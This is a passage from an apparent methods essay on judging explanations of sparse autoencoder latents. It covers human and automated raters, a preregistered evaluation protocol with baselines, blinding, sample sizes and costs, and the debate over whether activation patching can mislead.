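| Who receives an object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Completing an acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| The colour of an object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| What a box contains | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average on every task, so the published analyses contain real information despite their doubtful labels. The advantage is tiny on the colour task, where even the experts' groups score 0.02 and are barely distinct. On four of the five tasks, the two automated systems' groupings tended to agree better with the experts' when they scored higher on this test. On the Pythia task, score and agreement were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03).

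Nobody compares the agent's groups with a published answer, which removes one way that memorised labels could raise the score, but a system that remembers the published groups will still do well. The test also doesn't score the explanations, so an agent that correctly groups three heads that copy names gets full marks even if it says they count commas. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

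### Whether people should remain the standard

The errors in the published circuits are one of several reasons not to treat human answers as the truth. The workers Oikarinen and colleagues hired got nearly a quarter of image labels wrong. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), people and GPT-4 used a model's explanations to predict its answers to related questions. On one dataset, GPT-4 agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, and the study suggests that GPT-4 was less noisy. This is plausible. If two people each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they agree 82% of the time, but a rater who makes no mistakes agrees with each of them 90% of the time. If an automated rater is less noisy than people, low agreement with a person would be a poor reason to reject it.

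The case for using human raters is strongest when the claim is about human understanding. A description that confuses people has failed at its purpose even if a language model can use it, and researchers can't detect that failure from an automated score alone. For a claim about when a latent is active, researchers can run the model and measure the activations, so neither people nor language models need to be the standard. Human labels are only a substitute for that measurement and are often worse.

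People are also a weak check on a language model when both see the same evidence. In Jin and colleagues' study, a score of 0.92 means that GPT-5-mini got about 36 of 450 predictions wrong, if the 30 latents were typical of their SAEs. Annotators disagreed with the model on only about 12 predictions. Each prediction has two possible answers, so an annotator who agreed with a wrong prediction was also wrong. The annotators must therefore have shared at least 24 of the model's 36 mistakes, whereas two raters with the same error rate but independent errors would share about three.

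The likely cause is that the annotators and GPT-5-mini saw only passages that activate the latent strongly. In the paper's example, the strongest activation in each of the 15 passages is between 40.75 and 55.5, so neither the annotators nor GPT-5-mini could learn what activates the latent weakly. If the latent also responds to "curved" at an activation of 10, both will write "round shapes" and miss the passage about a curved wall. Annotators who had seen passages from the whole range of activation might have disagreed with GPT-5-mini more often, and some of those disagreements would have exposed its mistakes.

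## A rigorous protocol for judging explanations

Suppose a team trains two types of SAE, A and B, on the same layer of a language model and suspects that A's latents have more accurate explanations. The team could test this with the protocol below, which combines safeguards from interpretability studies, medicine, psychology and research on text generation.

### State the claim and what would refute it

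The team first needs a definition of "accurate" under which its claim could turn out to be false. For example, a rater could read a one-sentence explanation of a latent, then judge whether each of 20 new passages activates it, when 10 of them do. The explanation passes if the rater is right about at least 8 of the activating passages and at least 8 of the others. A rater guessing at random would pass it about 0.3% of the time. The team can then claim that explanations of randomly drawn latents pass more often for A than for B, and test that claim.

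*From Input to Output* similarly requires an explanation to score at least 0.8 both for covering activating texts and for ruling out others. It reports the harmonic mean of the two scores, but requiring only that mean to reach 0.8 would pass an explanation that covered every activating text and ruled out only two thirds of the others.

The team also decides which results would count against its claim. Suppose an advantage of less than 10 percentage points wouldn't justify switching to A. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 10 points, the result refutes the claim of a worthwhile advantage. If the interval includes both 0 and 10, the question is still open.

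This step takes only planning time and stops the team from redefining success after seeing the ratings, but it can't make a poor definition relevant. It is also uncommon. According to *Case Study: SAE Features*, an unsigned and undated web page, most papers on SAE latents don't say what would disprove a label. The page gives the example of a latent labeled "deception". Its activity on deceptive texts proves little if someone chose the label by looking at those same texts. A real test would include sarcasm and fiction, which resemble deception but should leave the latent inactive.

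### Preregister the plan

To preregister a study, researchers file their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that time-stamps them before data collection begins. They can still depart from the plan if they say so in the paper. The practice comes from medicine and psychology. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers that mentioned it in the main archive of language technology research. Interpretability researchers have adopted parts of it. For example, Colin and colleagues set their quality checks in advance, and *From Input to Output* kept its thresholds fixed.

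For A and B, the plan would include the pass rule, the number of latents, the reasons for excluding raters and the main analysis. Fixing the number of latents prevents optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until they like the result. If the team tested for a difference after each fifth of the ratings and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, its chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%.

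Van Miltenburg and colleagues say preregistration adds little work, but they accept that it leaves gaps, because nobody foresees every decision, and that a dishonest researcher could file several plans or file one after the study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that the term "preregistration" is ambiguous, since some people assume that reviewers assess the plan and others don't. Review before data collection offers more protection because reviewers can catch a bad design. In a registered report, the journal also agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, so a null result for A would still appear.

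### Sample the components and fix the denominator

The team draws latents at random from each whole dictionary so that it can't choose ones that favor A. It also records any sampled latents that turn out to be silent or too rare to test, because leaving them out unreported would change the denominator of the pass rate without readers knowing. Suppose 20% of A's latents are untestable and 55% of the rest pass, while 5% of B's are untestable and 50% of the rest pass. A leads by five points among testable latents, but B leads by 47.5% to 44% over the whole dictionary. The team should state in its plan which comparison is the main one, and report both in the paper.

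The dictionaries should also be the same size. Klotz and colleagues found that enlarging a dictionary can weaken the match between its latents and the attributes people see in images, so an effect of size could be mistaken for an effect of method.

One SAE of each type is not enough either, because its latents depend partly on the random starting point. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of their six vision models, and between 50% and 84% of the original latents had a close match in the second. Keeping only the matched latents changed no model's median click score by more than 3.3 points out of 100. A shift that small matters little for a difference of 15 points, but it could account for a difference of 3. The team could train three SAEs of each type and draw 50 latents from each, which takes more computing time but no extra rater time. The result would still apply only to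 this model, layer and corpus.

### Write explanations on one set of examples and test them on another

Before anyone reads the passages that activate a latent, the team splits them at random into a writing set and a test set. The split is by document, so that near-copies of one passage don't end up in both sets. One person writes the explanation from the writing set, and another uses that explanation to sort passages from the test set. Without the split, an explanation could pass by listing details of the examples it came from. The split needs no extra ratings, but it increases the number of rare latents that can't be tested. It also can't detect an explanation that fits only this corpus.

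If a language model writes the explanations, the team should develop the model's instructions on latents that won't be used in the evaluation. *From Input to Output* held out only 50 of the 250 latents in its main analysis for validation. The AI agent had interpreted the other 200 while building up its skills.

### Include weak activations and near misses

The 10 activating test passages include two from each fifth of the activation range, which exposes explanations that fit only the strongest activations. Of the 10 inactive passages, five are random and five are near misses. The near misses expose explanations that are too broad.

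If the team finds near misses by searching for passages that fit the explanation but don't activate the latent, a rater who applies the explanation correctly will get every one of them wrong. It would be fairer to choose inactive passages that resemble the activating ones, without looking at the explanation, because a rater can then use a precise explanation to rule them out. The paired images that Klotz and colleagues used for vision models serve a similar purpose.

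Finding these passages takes computing time and some manual checking. The resulting pass rate doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary text, where near misses are rarer, so the team should also report a separate score for each kind of passage.

### Add random baselines

Two baselines measure how much of the pass rate comes from something other than good explanations of a trained model. In the first, the team trains SAEs of both types on a copy of the model with random weights, and people explain and test 30 latents from each type. If these latents pass as often as latents from the trained model, passing is not evidence that the model learned anything. In the second, raters sort passages for each of 60 latents using a different latent's explanation. Any latent that passes shows that raters can find the activating passages just by noticing which passages resemble each other.

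With 60 latents, each baseline has a margin of error of up to 13 points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to make fine corrections. Interpretability researchers have tried both kinds of baseline, though mostly with language models as raters.

### Blind, train and screen the raters

Neither the writers nor the raters should know which latents come from A, from B or from a baseline. Each rater sees three latents from A, three from B and two baseline items in random order, so a strict rater lowers both methods' scores equally. Blinding takes almost no extra work, but it fails if the passages reveal the method, so raters should guess each latent's source at the end to check for this.

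Practice trials with feedback reduce mistakes by people who misunderstood the task, and attention checks remove people who aren't trying. Colin and colleagues used both. After screening, the results describe people who can do the task, and they may be better at it than the average user. Screening also won't reliably catch people who consult a chatbot, so the team can ask for a short written reason for each set of answers and inspect those.

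### Measure agreement, then analyse by component and rater

A second person independently rates 60 of the 300 latents from A and B. The team calculates agreement before the two raters discuss their answers, because discussion would make them agree more. High agreement wouldn't show that the raters are right. Discussion afterwards can reveal unclear instructions, but the main analysis uses the original answers.

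The 300 latents produce 6,000 answers about passages, and it is tempting to treat these as 6,000 independent pieces of evidence. But one bad explanation can spoil all 20 answers about its latent. Ignoring this could make the margin of error up to 4.5 times too small (the square root of 20). Psychologists often use a model that separates the sources of variation:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + effect of method + latent + writer + rater + SAE

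The team wants to estimate the effect of method, and the last four terms account for differences between individual latents, people and training runs. With only three SAEs of each type, the estimate for training runs will be rough. A simpler check is to subtract each rater's pass rate for B from their pass rate for A and average the differences, but neither analysis can correct for a biased sample.

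### Publish every item and rating

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how well 284 papers on generating long texts documented their human evaluations. They looked for 20 details, such as the number of raters, the instructions and the pay, and counted any mention. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer, and none reported all 20. Around half included the guidelines given to raters, 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The sample came from language technology conferences, so interpretability papers may be better or worse.

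Mei and colleagues offer a short example paragraph, about their own study, that covers most of the details. It gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions with a κ of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The mismatch doesn't affect their conclusions, but it shows why a summary is a poor substitute for the ratings themselves, which would let a reader calculate the right figures.

The team should publish each passage, activation, explanation and answer, with an anonymous code for each rater, along with the instructions, exclusions and analysis script. It could record other details of the study in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for describing such studies. In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2025) revised the form's questions after using it in many evaluations and added a tool for completing it. Publishing takes some preparation and can't supply evidence the study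 never collected, but it lets others find errors or apply a different pass mark.

### How many latents, and what it costs

The smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2s(1 − s)/n)

where *s* is the share that pass and *n* is the number of latents per method. If about half pass, 150 latents per method can detect a difference of 16 points and 600 can detect 8. Halving the difference takes four times as many latents.

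The smaller study could show that A is much better, but it would be unlikely to refute the claim. If the two methods had the same pass rate, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −11 to +11 points, which includes the 10-point advantage the team cares about. With 600 per method, the interval would run from about −6 to +6 and rule that advantage out.

A pilot by Colin and colleagues also supports testing more components rather than testing each one more thoroughly. They collected judgements on 80 neurons and simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets. Subsets of 60 neurons gave an average score within about 0.006 of the full result, partly because they included most of the 80. The spread of the results implies an error of about 0.013 across all the model's neurons, which is still small. Using all 80 neurons with one image and three trials each gave an error of 0.028, although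 the designs didn't all cost the same.

The study with 150 latents per method needs 840 trials:

| Task | Trials |
| --- | --- |
| Write explanations for A and B | 300 |
| Write explanations for the randomised models | 60 |
| Test the explanations for A and B | 300 |
| Repeat 60 of those tests with a second rater | 60 |
| Test the explanations for the randomised models | 60 |
| Test swapped explanations | 60 |

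At four minutes per trial, participants have 12 seconds for each of the 20 passages in a test, and slightly more time than the author in the Transluce study needed to describe a neuron. If each person spends eight minutes on practice and checks and then does eight trials at this pace, the study needs 105 people for 40 minutes each. Colin and colleagues excluded about one participant in seven, so the team should recruit 123.

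Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. Before Prolific's fee, the study would cost $984 at $12 an hour, or $8 per participant, and $1,312 at the roughly $16 an hour that Colin and colleagues paid. A study with 600 latents per method would cost about four times as much, or $3,900 to $5,200 before the fee.

The estimate depends heavily on the time per trial. If each trial took six minutes, a session would last 56 minutes and the cheaper version would cost $1,378. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually take, so a team that still paid $8 per session would be paying only $8.57 an hour. A short pilot would show whether trials take longer than planned.

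Most of the safeguards cost little by comparison:

| Step | Cost in this example | Use in interpretability studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refutable claim | Planning time | Rare |
| Preregistration | Planning time | In part; borrowed from medicine and psychology |
| Random sample, fixed denominator | Training extra SAEs | Random samples are common, several SAEs less so |
| Separate test examples | No rater time | Common with automated raters |
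| Weak activations and near misses | Finding the passages | Both tried, seldom together |
| Random baselines | 180 of 840 trials | Tried, mostly with automated raters |
| Blinding and random order | Setting up the display | Tried in several comparisons of methods |
| Training and screening | 8 of every 40 minutes, and 18 extra people | Tried in vision studies |
| Agreement before discussion | 60 of 840 trials | Tried in a few studies |
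| Analysis by latent and rater | Statistical work | In part; borrowed from psychology |
| Publishing everything | Preparing the files | In part; the datasheet comes from text generation |

### Why a claim about use needs an intervention

Even a perfect score on this protocol wouldn't show that the model uses a latent. A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes the reason clear. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input *x* to its output:

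h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit always equals the input, so raters could predict it perfectly. But its weight in the output is zero, so the network doesn't use it. Raters who see only activations can't distinguish it from the third unit, which alone determines the output. Changing each unit and watching the output would reveal the difference.

Before claiming that the model uses the latents from A as their explanations suggest, the team would set each latent to zero on new texts and check whether the output changes as predicted. It would compare the effect with that of zeroing other latents of similar strength, and also look for changes where the explanation predicts none. *Case Study: SAE Features* notes that researchers seldom measure such side effects, and that they often set latents to five or ten times their typical activation. Effects at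 that strength may not show what a latent normally does.

### How an intervention can mislead

Makelov and colleagues designed their network to show that interventions can also mislead. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. They can also replace only the component of the activations along a single direction.

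Suppose the network's input is 1, so its hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the team patches in values from an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This direction seems to carry the input, although the network never uses it. The first unit differs between the two inputs but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected but dormant, meaning it stays at zero unless someone intervenes. Patching the direction between them uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

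Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task in which the model works out which of two named people receives an object. The right answer is the person who isn't giving the object away. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction whose patch best makes the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They then measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100% the names are level on average, and above that the wrong name is ahead.

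| What they patched | Lead lost | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole neuron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the running total between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole neuron layer made the model favor the right name slightly more, so the large opposite effect of replacing one direction within the layer is suspicious. Removing the part of that direction that cannot reach the output also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the running total kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, as expected if the model really uses it.

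Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even the third unit of the small network fails it. By their calculation, the removal lowers that unit's patched output from 5 to 1.8.

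The patching formula in that calculation requires a direction of length 1, but removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't scale it back. With rescaling, the third unit passes and the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also passes with the same output. The test therefore can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling, because the network's output depends on a single weighted sum, which leaves only one connected direction. The neuron layer in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the test can be informative there.

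The two groups also disagree about the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues, who got about the same figure for that layer and 70% for the running total, read 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components may share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. On a typical prompt, the right name starts about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and losing 46.7% of its lead leaves it about six times as likely. That is a large drop in confidence, though it rarely changes the answer.

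Wu and colleagues criticize another experiment more strongly, one on recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for others. This is the same mistake as testing an explanation on the examples used to write it.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues agree that such effects will be common in neuron layers, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024. Whatever one calls the effect, a team that patches directions should test them on new prompts, patch the whole component for comparison and repeat the test without the disconnected part. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, and lower when they draw latents at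 random for a rating study.

### A cheaper version for exploratory work

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and a full protocol would slow it down for little benefit. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say exploratory work doesn't need preregistration and acknowledge that researchers often find their best hypotheses by looking at data. They recommend following up with a preregistered study on new data when feasible.

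An exploratory team can still use random sampling, separate test examples, blinding and published ratings, because these safeguards add almost no work. With 40 latents per method, one colleague could write the explanations in a little over five hours and another could test them in the same time. A study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more, so it is useful for finding large effects and faults in the design.

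A language model could rate many more latents, with people checking a sample, as Jin and colleagues did with 30. The sample should cover both methods and include near misses so the team can tell whether the automated rater favours one method. In vision, the approach of Klotz and colleagues needs no new ratings because it compares latents with attributes that people have already labelled, but it can only recognise concepts that have labels. Whichever shortcut the team takes, it should call the result exploratory and draw fresh latents for the confirmatory study.

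### Do strict protocols favour simple concepts?

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the preprint of *Beyond Top Activations*, that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. For example, a rater who has never programmed may reject a correct explanation of a latent that activates on a programming construct.

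What raters know could decide the comparison between methods A and B. Suppose 60% of A's latents and 30% of B's respond to everyday concepts, and the rest respond to specialised ones. If lay raters pass 80% of the everyday latents and 20% of the specialised ones, A scores 56% and B scores 38%. If experts pass 80% of both kinds, both methods score 80%. A's 18-point lead with lay raters would then come entirely from their lack of specialised knowledge, and rating more latents would make the team more confident in the lead without correcting it.

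The objection is weaker against other parts of the protocol. A simple explanation scores worse on near misses if it is too broad, and worse on weak activations if it is too narrow. Separating writers from testers also helps with specialised latents, because applying a rule is often easier than finding it. Few lay raters would work out the rule for the "board" latent described earlier, but most could apply it once an interpretability researcher had written it down.

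Some explanations will still need expert testers. The team could have a language model sort the latents by subject before any ratings, send a random sample of the specialised ones to both experts and lay raters, and report the two pass rates separately. Experts cost more, and the sorting will contain mistakes. But if the claim is that ordinary users can understand the latents, the team shouldn't correct for low scores from lay raters, because those scores count against the claim.
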